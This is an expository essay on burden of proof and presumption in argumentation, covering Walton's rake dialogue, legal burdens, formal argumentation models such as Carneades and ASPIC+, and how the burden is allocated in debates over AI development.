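Walton analyzes the argument about the rake using rules he adapts from Charles Hamblin. In Hamblin's system, someone asked "Why A?" can assert A, deny being committed to A, or give premises that support A. Walton also accepts premises that support a claim only for the most part. Under his rules, neither person can hold up the discussion by demanding proof of common knowledge that both accepted at the outset, such as that Los Angeles is in California.

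The argument has seven moves, and the local burdens change with each of them:

| Move | What happens | What someone has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks why anyone should think that Bob stole Kathy's rake. | Alfred has to give a reason. |
| 2 | Alfred says that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard. | Dana has to accept this or respond. |
| 3 | Dana asks for a reason to believe it. | Alfred has to give one. |
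| 4 | Alfred says that Mary saw Bob take the rake. | Dana has to respond or fall behind. |
| 5 | Dana says that Mary has lied in the past. | Alfred has to defend Mary's word or find other support. |
| 6 | Alfred asks Dana to show that Bob did not steal the rake. | Dana has to give a reason, and Alfred still has to deal with Mary. |
| 7 | Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought the rake. | Alfred has to answer this, and still has to deal with Mary. |

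The global burdens stay the same throughout. Alfred still has to show that Bob stole the rake, and Dana that he did not.

Move 6 resembles the argument from ignorance, but Alfred does not conclude that Bob is guilty because nobody can prove him innocent. He only asks Dana to give a reason for having claimed that Bob was innocent. His mistake is to change the subject while Mary's honesty is in doubt. This also hurts his case by giving Dana a chance to mention the bill of sale. Bob could not have stolen the rake if he owned it, so Walton thinks Dana wins unless Alfred can discredit the document, perhaps by showing that it is for a different rake.

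Walton suggests it might be fair to hold Alfred to a higher standard of proof from the start, because theft is a serious accusation. Kauffeld's account gives every accuser a burden of proof but does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Walton's suggestion at least ties the standard to the seriousness of the charge.

A question can create a local burden for the person who asks it. Walton imagines a member of parliament who asks why the government has singled out her constituents for "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister replies that the government is retraining workers as humanely as it can. By answering this way, he lets her description of the cuts stand, when he should first have asked her to show that they were savage.

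A person's conduct can also create a burden. If Alice smokes a cigarette while arguing that nobody should smoke because it is unhealthy, her listeners can fairly ask her to explain herself. If she cannot, she is a less persuasive advocate, but they should not conclude that smoking is healthy.

According to Walton, Hahn and Oaksford accept in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that a discussion may need a global burden, but they question the need for local ones. Walton takes the question seriously because people who want to persuade each other already have good reason to support their claims. But sometimes a person would rather not support a claim. Alfred hoped to do better by dropping the subject of Mary at move 6, and a rule about local burdens lets Dana insist that he return to it.

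### Presuming that the rake is Kathy's

Alfred and Dana both speak of "Kathy's rake" until the last move, although neither has shown that it belongs to her. Walton's theory of presumption fits this exchange. In papers from 1992 and 1993, he treated presuming as a speech act that falls between assuming and asserting. If Alfred only assumes for the sake of argument that the rake is Kathy's, Dana can drop the assumption at any time. If he asserts it, he has to support it when Dana asks. If he presumes it, he need not prove it, but Dana will need a reason to reject it later.

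Godden and Walton set out the conditions for this speech act, which fit the rake as follows:

- Placement: Alfred brings in the proposition, either openly or as an unstated part of his reasoning. Dana has a chance to reject it. If Dana lets it pass, it becomes a commitment of both.
- Retraction: Either of them can later withdraw it for a good reason, such as new evidence or an exceptional circumstance. Otherwise Dana has to leave it in place long enough for Alfred to use it in his argument.
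- Burden: At first Alfred has to show that the proposition is useful to the argument. Once it is in place, the burden of proof falls on Dana if Dana wants to rebut it.

Dana let the presumption pass at move 1 and rebutted it with the bill of sale at move 7.

Walton says that presumptions operate only once the argument is under way, whereas the parties set burdens of proof at the opening. Bodlović points out that Walton also uses presumptions for claims that everyone already accepts, so that no one has to prove them. The presumption about the rake is one of these, and it was in place before anyone had argued for anything. Walton could drop the restriction on when presumptions operate, but then it would be harder to tell a presumption from part of the global burden. He and Godden had criticized Cronkhite for leaving presumption with no function of its own.

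Godden and Walton find another problem in Walton's conditions. A presumption burdens Alfred as little as an assumption does and helps him as much as an assertion does, so he should presume every premise he can. On noticing this, Dana should refuse every presumption he offers. The conditions also leave it unclear whether Dana needs a reason to refuse a presumption at the outset.

In *Dialectical and Heuristic Arguments*, Macagno (2010) argues that a presumption, unlike an assumption, needs some ground. It makes sense to say "I assume that Bob is ill, but there are no grounds to believe it", but not if we replace "assume" with "presume". Similarly, Alfred can presume that a rake in Kathy's yard is hers, but he cannot presume that Bob is a thief just because it would help him win the argument.

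By 2008 Walton thought his earlier theory was incomplete. Erik Krabbe, a philosopher who had worked with him on dialogue, told him in an email that he would use the term "proposing a presumption" for what Walton called a presumption. Walton accepted the distinction. His conditions had described how people put a presumption forward but not what they put forward, so he defined presumption at two levels.

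At the level of inference, a presumption follows from a fact and a rule that has exceptions, much as in Ullmann-Margalit's account. The rake was in Kathy's yard, and things in a person's yard normally belong to that person, so presumably the rake is hers. At the level of dialogue, the presumption shifts an evidential burden to Dana, who must bring evidence against it or let Alfred go on. The justification is practical, because if Alfred says "You prove it isn't hers" and Dana says "You prove it is", they will never get to whether Bob took the rake.

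Walton adds that a conclusion is no longer a presumption if the evidence is enough to prove it by itself. He compares a man who vanishes from a city for years with a hiker who vanishes in cold mountains where nobody has ever survived for a week. We presume that the first man is dead, but in such mountains the lack of any sign of life is itself evidence that the hiker is dead.

This distinction is hard to apply. In the same paper, Walton discusses historians who searched tombstones and military writings and found no example of the Romans decorating a soldier after his death. He calls their conclusion that the Romans did not do so a classic case of presumptive reasoning. But the historians also relied on finding nothing where they would have expected evidence, so by his own test their conclusion looks more like the one about the hiker. Most presumptions probably rest on both evidence and convenience,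 in varying amounts.

### When a question needs backing

Walton takes another example from Krabbe. Wilma says that the fine skating weather will last and cites the forecast as her reason. Bruce asks, "So what?" She replies that forecasts are usually trustworthy and asks why this one should be different. Bruce had been asking for reasons, but now he has to give one for distrusting the forecast, so he and Wilma have exchanged roles.

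Wilma's argument follows what Walton calls an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of everyday reasoning such as relying on an expert. Each scheme comes with critical questions that an opponent can ask. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) explains that the answers normally need arguments of their own, so using one scheme leads to a series of exchanges.

Some critical questions put the burden back on the arguer as soon as somebody asks them. If Bruce asks whether the forecast covers the lake where they want to skate, Wilma should be able to tell him. Walton holds that other questions defeat an argument only if the questioner has evidence to support them. If Bruce asks whether the forecaster is lying, Wilma can fairly ask why he thinks so. Dana made a stronger challenge at move 5 by saying that Mary had lied before. Merely asking whether Mary might be lying would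 have given Alfred much less to answer.

Feteris made a similar distinction between the conditions that an arguer has to prove and the exceptions that an opponent has to raise. Two people can again disagree about which is which, and asking what normally happens helps them decide. Forecasters seldom lie, so a person who suspects a lie should explain why. But a forecast for one town often does not hold for a lake 30 miles away, so a person who applies it to the lake should show that it holds there.

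### The same burdens in court

Walton matches the global burden with the burden of persuasion. Both apply from beginning to end and determine who has won. He counts the burden of production and the tactical burden as local burdens, because both depend on what has happened so far.

Walton illustrates the burden of production, which he also calls the evidential burden, with the English Theft Act. If the police find a man carrying a tool made for burglary, that counts as evidence that he meant to use it that way. He then has to offer some evidence of another use, or the court will accept the presumption. A locksmith, for example, could show that he was on his way to a customer. The prosecution would still have to persuade the jury that the man was guilty.

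Some presumptions in court shift the burden of persuasion instead, as Morgan wanted, and Macagno notes that others require only a denial from the other side. The outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) depended on whether a presumption could shift the burden of persuasion. Once the prosecution had proved an intentional and unlawful killing, Maine law presumed malice unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after a sudden provocation. The Court held that once the defendant had properly raised the issue, which required only some evidence, the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had not acted in the heat of passion.

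Walton's theory of presumption mostly concerns the burden of production. Lawyers disagree about whether this burden ever shifts. Prakken and Sartor say it does not, because a party either meets it or fails to. In their view, the tactical burden shifts instead. Walton suspects that the two sides define the term differently.

The disagreement still affects the running record, because a tactical burden is only a practical need. When Dana asks for a reason at move 1, Alfred has a duty to give one or withdraw the accusation. After he cites Mary at move 4, Dana has no duty to reply, but she would be losing if she didn't. Walton's term "local burden" covers both cases, so anyone who uses it still has to ask, as Kauffeld does, whether a person owes an argument or only needs one.

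### Arguing about who has to argue

Suppose Dana refuses to answer at move 6 and says that the accuser has to prove his case. Alfred replies that the rake is in Bob's shed, and that a man who has his neighbor's property should explain how he got it. Their argument has shifted from whether Bob is a thief to who has to prove what. Krabbe calls a discussion about the conduct of another discussion a metadialogue. Walton thinks arguers can settle disputes over the burden of proof this way, with a mediator or judge if they have one, and then return to the original question.

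Godden and Walton place the burden of proof in such a metadialogue on whoever wants to use the disputed presumption rule. Alfred therefore has to defend his rule about neighbors' property. He might say that only Bob knows how he got the rake. If Alfred fails to convince Dana, the rule does not apply and he again has to prove the theft. This is useful because even a stalemate about the rule has a result.

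But Alfred could answer that "the accuser has to prove his case" is also a rule and that Dana should defend it. They could then argue about who has the burden of proof in the metadialogue, and step back again to settle that. In court, a judge would stop them. Walton's 2014 book, *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*, devotes a chapter to such problems. His main remedy, proposed in 2007, is to settle the global burden at the start so that it can guide later disputes about local burdens. This works for people who did settle it, but those who never agreed on anything at the start face the difficulty Sidgwick described, because no authority can decide for them.

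In November 2006 the television host Glenn Beck asked Keith Ellison, the first Muslim elected to the U.S. Congress, to prove that he was not working with the country's enemies. Beck added that he was not accusing Ellison of anything. Ellison replied that his constituents knew how much he loved his country, and that he did not need to prove his patriotism. Walton thinks the logically correct reply was to demand evidence, but that this might have looked weak. Ellison instead presumed his own patriotism and left Beck with the burden of disputing it.

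In his later work on deliberation, Walton required a person who fears harm to first bring at least a little evidence of it. Without this requirement, we could make anyone prove anything by naming a serious enough danger. Beck had brought no evidence, so the great harm a disloyal member of Congress could do doesn't justify his demand for proof.

### Does the burden really shift?

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that only the initiative passes back and forth in a discussion, while the burden of proof stays where it is. They and Walton largely agree. Walton's global burden does not move either, and he says Hamblin's idea of initiative appears to be the same as a local burden.

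Walton concedes slightly too much here. At move 6 the initiative passes to Dana, but Alfred still has to deal with Mary, so we have to track more than whose turn it is. A presumption can also affect whether a claim has to be proved at all, as well as the order of the arguments. If Bob had had no bill of sale, Alfred would never have had to prove that the rake was Kathy's. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser could call Kathy's ownership a shared starting point, but they would have to add that Dana may stop accepting it after finding good evidence against it.

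Bodlović's more serious objection starts from Walton's own method of judging arguments. Walton sorts dialogues into types by their shared goals and approves of an argument if it contributes to the goal. The goal of a persuasion dialogue is to resolve a conflict of opinions about whether something is true. The inconvenience of having to prove that the rake is Kathy's is no reason to think it is hers. Without this practical reason, Alfred has only weak evidence, which is not enough to shift a burden to Dana.

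Convenience does count in a deliberation, where people are deciding what to do. But Alfred then has to defend his proposal to take Kathy's ownership for granted, like any other proposal. If he defends it well, Dana has to answer, as with any good argument. Bodlović concludes that a presumption doesn't shift the burden of proof in a special way in either type of dialogue. He also considers whether Alfred and Dana could leave the persuasion dialogue for a deliberation and then return, but he finds that the deliberation would involve only an ordinary practical argument.

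That is true of the deliberation, but the shift happens after they return. "The rake is Kathy's" is a different claim from "We should take it for granted that the rake is Kathy's." Alfred has an ordinary burden of proof for the second claim, and convenience is a good reason to accept it. Once Dana accepts it, Alfred no longer has to prove the first claim, and Dana has to disprove it. Legislators likewise have to argue for a seven-year rule in the ordinary way, but a wife who relies on the rule does not have to prove that her husband is dead.

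Bodlović is still right that convenience cannot support the claim itself. Dana could refuse to take Kathy's ownership for granted, and it would be hard to say that Dana was mistaken about the rake. Even if Dana agrees, and Alfred then proves that Bob took the rake without permission and meant to keep it, Alfred will have shown only that if the rake was Kathy's, Bob stole it.

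## Formal models of burden of proof in legal argument

Walton tracked the burdens in the argument about the rake by hand, updating them after each of the seven moves. A lawsuit can contain hundreds of arguments. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written programs that record such arguments and work out which side is winning.

These programs need burdens of proof because the evidence often fails to settle a case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a court still decides such a case, by applying rules about which side bears the consequences of an unproven fact. A program without such rules could only stop or pick the likelier story, and picking the likelier story would mean convicting a defendant whose guilt was only slightly more probable than his innocence.

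### How arguments defeat each other

Many of these programs use a kind of graph that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Each point in the graph is an argument, and arrows run from each argument to those it defeats. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) discusses such graphs as a way to explain the conclusions of legal software.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor illustrate the idea with Dutch law in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009). Suppose Emma has signed a contract, and people disagree about whether she had the legal capacity to do so:

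- Argument A: Emma is a person and not a minor, so she has legal capacity.
- Argument B: Emma is under 18, so she is a minor.
- Argument C: Emma is under 18 but married, so she is not a minor.

B defeats A. C defeats B, because lawyers prefer a specific rule about married people to a general one about people under 18. An argument is accepted, or "in", if every argument that defeats it is "out", and it is "out" if at least one argument that defeats it is "in". Nothing defeats C, so C is in, B is out and A is in again.

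If two equally credible witnesses contradict each other, each one's testimony defeats the other's, and a cautious program labels both undecided. Prakken and Sartor call a claim justified if an argument for it survives every conflict, overruled if all the arguments for it fail, and defensible if the conflict remains unresolved.

Some formal models of legal argument use a game to determine whether a claim is justified. A proponent defends the claim and an opponent attacks it. The opponent only has to raise a doubt, so an attack counts even if the two arguments defeat each other. The proponent has to remove the doubt with an argument that defeats the attack and is not defeated by it. The party with the burden of persuasion plays the proponent, and therefore loses if the conflict remains unresolved.

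### What shifts during a murder trial

The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion before anyone testifies, but the tactical burden depends on the arguments available so far. Prakken and Sartor compute it by playing an argument game with those arguments, and the side that would lose has the burden.

Their main example is a murder trial with a plea of self-defense. Suppose Frank has killed Leo. The prosecution has the burdens of production and persuasion for the killing and for Frank's intent. Frank has the burden of production for self-defense, but once he has met it, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that he did not act in self-defense. The tactical burden changes as follows:

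| What has just happened | Who would probably lose if the trial ended now | Who has the tactical burden |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecution proves that Frank killed Leo intentionally. | Frank | Frank |
| A barman testifies that Leo threatened Frank with a knife. | The prosecution | The prosecution |
| A neighbor testifies convincingly that Frank had time to run away. | Frank | Frank |
| Frank shows that the neighbor was Leo's friend. | The prosecution | The prosecution |

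The prosecution has the burden of persuasion in every row. Frank meets his burden of production when the barman testifies, provided the judge thinks reasonable people could believe from that evidence that he acted in self-defense. After that, nobody asks again whether he has met it. Prakken and Sartor conclude that only the tactical burden shifts, and that lawyers who say the burden of production shifts are confusing it with the tactical burden.

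Wigmore had a reason for saying that the burden of producing evidence can shift to the defendant. When a party fails to produce evidence, the judge can decide the issue without letting the jury consider it. If a plaintiff's evidence were so strong that the judge would do this unless the defendant answered, the defendant would need to answer because of a legal rule, as well as to avoid losing the jury. Prakken and Sartor could reply that the law has given the defendant a new burden rather than moving the plaintiff's, but for the defendant this difference is mostly a matter of wording.

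The tactical burden also depends on an estimate of who would win, because Frank's lawyer does not know until the trial ends whether the jury will find the neighbor convincing. The burden is heavier for the prosecution, which has to remove the doubt about self-defense, than for Frank, who only has to raise it.

Civil cases complicate the game, because each side may have something to prove. Suppose a seller sues a woman over a contract, and she replies that she was insane when she accepted his offer. The seller has to prove the offer and the acceptance, and she has to prove her insanity. If the evidence about her insanity is balanced, she loses on that point, even though an opponent in the original game only had to raise a doubt. In 2001 Prakken changed the game so that a party can be the proponent of one claim and the opponent of another.

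The woman might instead deny that she accepted the offer. If two witnesses say that she did, she can attack their honesty, and she needs only to raise enough doubt. She has a burden of persuasion for insanity because it is an exception to a legal rule about contracts, whereas the witnesses' dishonesty is an exception only to the ordinary generalization that two witnesses who agree are usually right.

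### Three kinds of premise

Walton thought that some critical questions shift the burden back to the arguer merely by being asked, while others do so only when backed by evidence. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds this distinction into a program by sorting an argument's premises into three kinds.

Suppose a pathologist testifies at Frank's trial that Leo died from a single blow. The prosecution argues that he did, because an expert says so. Carneades treats the parts of this argument differently:

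- That she is a pathologist and that she said this are ordinary premises. The prosecution has to support them even if nobody questions them.
- That she based her opinion on evidence is an assumption. It holds until Frank's lawyer questions it, and then the prosecution has to support it.
- That she is unreliable is an exception. The argument stands unless Frank's lawyer produces evidence of her unreliability.

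Once the court has accepted or rejected one of these statements, the program follows that decision and the burden on the point disappears.

People still have to decide what kind each premise is. Gordon and colleagues treat unreliability as an exception because finding one occasion when an expert was unreliable is easier than showing there were none. This reason is sensible, and much like van Eemeren and Houtlosser's reason for letting the easier defense come first, but it did not come from the program.

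### Standards of proof in symbols

Carneades also needs a standard of proof to decide whether a claim is acceptable. The 2007 paper defined some simple standards but did not claim that they matched legal ones. Gordon and Walton's 2009 definitions, which Macagno and Walton restate, are closer to those courts use.

An argument is applicable if its premises hold and no exception defeats it. Let s be the weight of the strongest applicable argument supporting a claim, and let o be the weight of the strongest applicable argument opposing it, or zero if there is none. The standards are:

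- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- Preponderance of the evidence: s > o.
- Clear and convincing evidence: s > o, s > α and s − o > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: the claim meets the clear and convincing standard, and o < γ.

The threshold α keeps a weak argument from succeeding just because nobody opposes it. The margin β requires the argument for a claim to be clearly stronger than the argument against it. The limit γ keeps a claim from succeeding if a strong argument against it remains, even when the argument for it is much stronger.

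Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so three witnesses with a weight of 0.5 each do not outweigh one witness with a weight of 0.6. Walton had the same difficulty with separate reports of a fire. Prakken has shown how to combine several arguments into one, but somebody still has to judge the weight of the combination.

Suppose the jury gives the neighbor's testimony that Frank could have run away a weight of 0.7, and the barman's testimony about the knife a weight of 0.5. Let α be 0.6 and β be 0.3. The prosecution has to show that Frank did not act in self-defense. On the preponderance standard it succeeds, because 0.7 > 0.5. On the clear and convincing standard it fails, because the difference between the weights is only 0.2, which is less than β. It therefore also fails to prove its claim beyond reasonable doubt, and Frank is acquitted.

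If Frank has the burden of persuasion instead, we test the claim that he did act in self-defense. The weights are swapped, so s is 0.5 and o is 0.7, and Frank fails every standard stricter than a scintilla of evidence.

| Standard | The prosecution has to disprove self-defense | Frank has to prove self-defense |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 0.7 > 0.5, so Frank loses. | 0.5 < 0.7, so Frank loses. |
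| Clear and convincing | 0.7 − 0.5 < 0.3, so Frank wins. | 0.5 < 0.7, so Frank loses. |

Under the preponderance standard, moving the burden makes no difference here, because the prosecution has the stronger argument either way. Under the clear and convincing standard, the burden decides the outcome whenever neither side could prove its claim, which happens if the two weights are within 0.3 of each other or if neither is above 0.6.

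If Leo's family sues Frank for damages, the burden does move to Frank, because the defendant in a civil case has to prove self-defense. Gordon and colleagues compare this to the case of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder but later lost a civil suit over the same killing. Simpson denied the killing and did not plead self-defense, so his case better illustrates the lower standard of proof in civil cases than a shift in the burden.

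### Do the weights have to be probabilities?

Frank's weights of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2, so they cannot be the probabilities of a claim and its denial. If p were the probability that he did not act in self-defense, a margin of 0.3 would require p − (1 − p) > 0.3, or p > 0.65.

Gordon and Walton leave α, β and γ without fixed values. Macagno and Walton defend this by pointing out that courts have often refused to define reasonable doubt by a number. The weights only record judgments such as "somewhat stronger" and "much stronger".

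Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo also reject probabilities, because they think jurors compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that odds are a comparison too. A probability of 0.65, for example, means odds of about 1.9 to 1 for the prosecution's account over Frank's. This is a good answer to the objection that probabilities cannot compare explanations, but jurors may still have no reliable way to arrive at 1.9.

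### Putting the burden into the rule for defeat

The Carneades model cannot easily represent self-defense in a murder trial, because the defendant has to produce evidence of it but the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defense. Self-defense starts as an exception to the murder charge, so the defendant has to raise it. If it remained an exception after the witnesses had testified, the defendant would be convicted for failing to prove it. In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor point out that the user therefore has to rewrite the charge partway through the trial, making "the defendant did not act in self-defense" an ordinary premise that the prosecution has to prove.

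This creates another problem. If the prosecution shows that the barman was in Spain on the night of the killing, no evidence of self-defense remains, so the plea should fail. But the rewritten charge still requires a positive argument that Frank did not act in self-defense, and discrediting the barman does not provide one.

The 2007 version changed the standard for self-defense in an attempt to avoid rewriting the charge. The plea stood unless the best argument against it had priority over the best argument for it. But if the barman was in Spain and nobody else has testified, there is no argument against the plea, so it stands without any evidence.

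Prakken and Sartor instead build the burden into the rule for when one argument defeats another. They use ASPIC+, a framework that constructs arguments from premises and rules and places them in one of Dung's graphs. They also distinguish two kinds of burden of persuasion. A default burden belongs to the side making the main claim, and if that side fails, its claim is merely unproved. The law creates an inverted burden when it requires the other side to prove part of its reply. If that side fails, the court accepts the opposite of what it had to prove.

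Suppose two arguments with opposite conclusions have weights a and b, and the standard requires a margin of β. The argument with weight a defeats the other if:

- a > b + β, when its conclusion has an inverted burden
- a ≥ b, when its conclusion has a default burden
- a + β ≥ b, when its conclusion has no burden

At Frank's trial, the prosecution has the default burden. Its argument defeats his because 0.7 ≥ 0.5, but his also defeats the prosecution's because 0.5 + 0.3 ≥ 0.7. Self-defense remains possible, so the prosecution has not proved murder. In the family's civil suit, Frank has an inverted burden and β is zero. His argument does not defeat the family's because 0.5 is not greater than 0.7, but theirs defeats his. The court therefore accepts that he did not act in self-defense.

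The results are the same as before, but nobody has to rewrite the charge. If the barman turns out to have been in Spain, Frank's argument fails and the prosecution wins without a further argument. This improves on Carneades, but Prakken and Sartor left some work unfinished, including a full rule for how a burden on one claim affects the burdens on the claims that support it.

### Losing because a doubt remains

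Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, handle lingering doubt more directly. They label every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An ordinary argument is "out" only if an "in" argument defeats it. An argument for a claim with a burden of persuasion is also "out" if an "undecided" argument defeats it.

In one example, a doctor fails to diagnose a patient's cancer, which spreads and becomes incurable. By law, the doctor must pay unless she proves that she took proper care, which she can do by showing that she followed the medical guidelines. The evidence on whether she followed them is balanced.

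Without a burden of persuasion, the program leaves the guidelines, the doctor's care and her liability all undecided. If she has to prove that she took care, the undecided argument about the guidelines is enough for the program to reject her argument. Nothing else counts against her liability, so she has to pay.

But the claim that she was careless remains undecided. In Prakken and Sartor's model, the court would accept that she was careless because she failed to prove the opposite. In Calegari and colleagues' model, the court also orders her to pay, but without accepting that she was careless. Leaving the claim undecided seems better for anyone who later wants to know what happened, such as a medical board deciding whether she should keep her license.

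An earlier paper, Calegari and Sartor's *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), explains why the doubt about the guidelines matters. To meet a burden of persuasion, an argument must beat the arguments for the opposite conclusion, and the steps leading to its own conclusion must be free of unresolved conflict.

Carneades, for example, treats such doubts differently. Suppose a shoe print suggests that Gail committed a burglary, but she says she was at a wedding. One guest remembers seeing her there, and another, equally credible, says she never came. If Gail's alibi has to be better supported than its denial, Carneades rejects the alibi and then ignores it. It then finds Gail guilty because nothing else opposes the shoe print.

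If a program discards a disputed alibi when deciding whether a defendant is guilty, logicians say that it blocks ambiguity. Critics of this approach think the alibi should still count against her guilt, and they compare it to a zombie because it is neither alive nor fully dead. If a program instead lets doubt about the alibi carry over to the question of guilt, logicians say that it propagates ambiguity.

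Gordon and colleagues reply that whoever chose the standard of proof for the alibi gave Gail the burden of proving it, and she did not meet that burden. This explains why the alibi does not count against her guilt, but it does not justify that result in a criminal trial, where Gail should not have to prove her alibi. If the model's user required only a scintilla of evidence for the alibi, it would count against her guilt.

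According to *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017), the logician Guido Governatori found other counterintuitive results in Gordon and Walton's standards. He proposed that proof beyond reasonable doubt should propagate ambiguity. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) requires a logic to offer both methods and state which one a proof uses. It recommends the cautious method when the penalty for being wrong outweighs the benefit of being right, which is a good reason to use that method at Gail's trial.

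### Presumptions as rules with exceptions

Prakken and Sartor represent a legal presumption as a defeasible rule. In an example that Macagno and Walton discuss, a man demands compensation for damage to his bicycle. He has to prove that he owns it, and Dutch law lets him do so by showing that he possesses it:

possession ⇒ ownership

The double arrow means that ownership follows unless something defeats the inference. Macagno and Walton object that the rule alone leaves out how the burden shifts to the other side.

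Prakken and Sartor's later model can represent that shift and help distinguish Thayer's view from Morgan's. Suppose the defendant brings evidence that the man had borrowed the bicycle, and it is as strong as the evidence from possession. Thayer would leave the burden of persuasion on ownership with the plaintiff, who would then lose, whereas Morgan would have the presumption invert the burden and place it on the defendant, so the plaintiff would win. The rule about possession is the same in both cases, so the program needs a separate instruction about the burden.

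In an early version of Carneades, Gordon and colleagues used the word "presumption" for what they now call an assumption. They changed the name because an opponent can put an assumption in doubt just by questioning it, but has to bring evidence against a legal presumption.

### What a challenger owes in return

Most of these models let the challenger use arguments that contradict each other. In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) think this can be unfair to the defender. In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr. Green says he saw her leave by the east exit.

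Mrs. White can answer Mustard by saying that he was with her in the lounge all evening. Professor Plum can answer Green by saying that Green was with him in the study. But White also says that Plum was in the lounge, and Plum says that White was in the study, so Scarlett cannot rely on both. On the usual approach her claim fails, because she has no single consistent answer to both accusers.

Andrews and colleagues would require the challenger to choose a consistent line of attack. Scarlett can then call White if the challenger relies on Mustard, or Plum if he relies on Green, so her claim is "tenable". In the ordinary tenability game, both sides have to defend the arguments they use, while in the game they call strong tenability, only Scarlett does.

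The consistency rule is fair when the accusations really are rivals. It is less convincing here, because Mustard and Green disagree about the exit but agree that Scarlett was in the library. A jury might reasonably think one of them misremembered the door. Andrews and colleagues do not try to represent legal burdens or standards of proof directly, but their games show that a burden can also depend on what the challenger has to defend.

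### Where the allocation comes from

Anyone who encodes legislation as a computer program must also allocate the burdens of proof. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a programming system, based on a Japanese theory of how judges decide cases, that separates legal rules from their exceptions and represents the burden of proof. *PYTHEN* (2026) describes a Python framework that also records conditions and exceptions separately. In either system, listing careful treatment as an exception to a doctor's liability gives a different result from listing carelessness as a condition of it.

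None of these models can determine from the evidence alone who should have the burden, and none supplies the weights, which come from a jury or some other audience. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, similarly calls burden of proof "a parameter of external adjudication".

*Formalising Arguments about the Burden of Persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor 2007) is a partial exception, because it presents a logic that lets the parties argue about who bears the burden. In the doctor's case, the patient could argue that the doctor should bear it because the doctor has the medical records. The doctor could reply that people who make accusations should prove them. The program could then determine which argument wins and use the result to decide who has to pay.

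But the program would still need a reason to prefer one argument to the other. A court can look for one in a statute or an earlier case. Alfred and Dana could enter their rival rules about who had the burden in their dispute over the rake, but the program would leave that question undecided unless they already agreed on which rule takes priority, or on who loses when neither does.

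## Who proposes change in disputes over AI development

People who argue about AI often claim that the other side has the burden of proof. In online forums, one person places it on anyone who wants to restrict a technology, and another places it on anyone who wants to build something that might do great harm. Like Alfred and Dana, they have two rival rules and no judge to choose between them. Many people in these disputes appeal to the status quo instead, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

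### Four versions of the status quo

The status quo might be the systems now in use. Suppose a company has trained a model that is much better than its current one at finding security holes in software. If the company wants to release the new model, it is proposing a change. A critic who wants the company to withdraw its current model is also proposing a change.

The status quo might also be the continuing growth of AI capabilities. Companies have released more capable models year after year and plan to continue. On this view, a company that develops the next model is carrying on as before, and anyone who wants it to pause is proposing a change. Brock and his colleagues similarly thought of the status quo in policy debate as something already in motion.

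A third candidate is the law, which makes the sponsor of a new bill the one proposing change. People can look the law up, but it does not always match what companies and officials do. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. At the federal level, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), an executive order provides only for a voluntary review before release. Yet in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and planned a broad launch only after the administration gave it the go-ahead. The Center for American Progress thinks this formalized a practice of government approval. A senator who wants to require approval by statute would therefore change the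 written law much more than the practice.

Finally, the status quo might be a world without superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. In that case, the companies trying to build it are proposing a very large change.

The dispute over purgatory was about which doctrine was older. People arguing about AI may agree on all the dates and still disagree about whether the presumption should protect a set of products, a trend, a body of law or the present position of human beings. They can also switch between these when it suits them, though a company that tells investors its next model will transform the economy cannot easily tell a regulator that releasing it is business as usual.

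### How the wording assigns the roles

In academic debate, the resolution determines who bears the burden of proof, and people arguing about AI can choose among very different resolutions. Suppose a company wants to release a model, a critic thinks it is too dangerous, and their arguments are equally strong. Whether the model should be released then depends on which resolution they were debating.

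"AI poses an existential threat", which is close to the motion in the 2023 Munk Debate, is a factual claim. The critic who affirms it has to defend it, but if she fails, the company has still not shown that its model is safe. The sentence is vague about how likely human extinction has to be for it to be true. Two people who both put the chance at 2 percent may disagree about it, one affirming it because 2 percent is alarmingly high and the other denying it because extinction is very unlikely.

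The critic also has to argue for the claim "Development should be paused", and she has more to show. She needs to explain why a pause would reduce the danger and why its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, much as the affirmative had to defend free buses. If the arguments are balanced, the company continues developing its model.

If the proposition under debate is "This model may be released," the company has the burden of proof, and the model is not released if the arguments are balanced. Zarefsky would have judges presume any such proposition false until somebody defends it, but his rule does not help the company and the critic decide which proposition to debate.

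The wording also determines whether a skeptic has anything to defend. Someone who only asks for better evidence of an extinction risk has taken no standpoint. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Calling it speculative criticizes the case for it, but calling it very unlikely is a claim of her own, which a pragma-dialectician would expect her to defend if asked.

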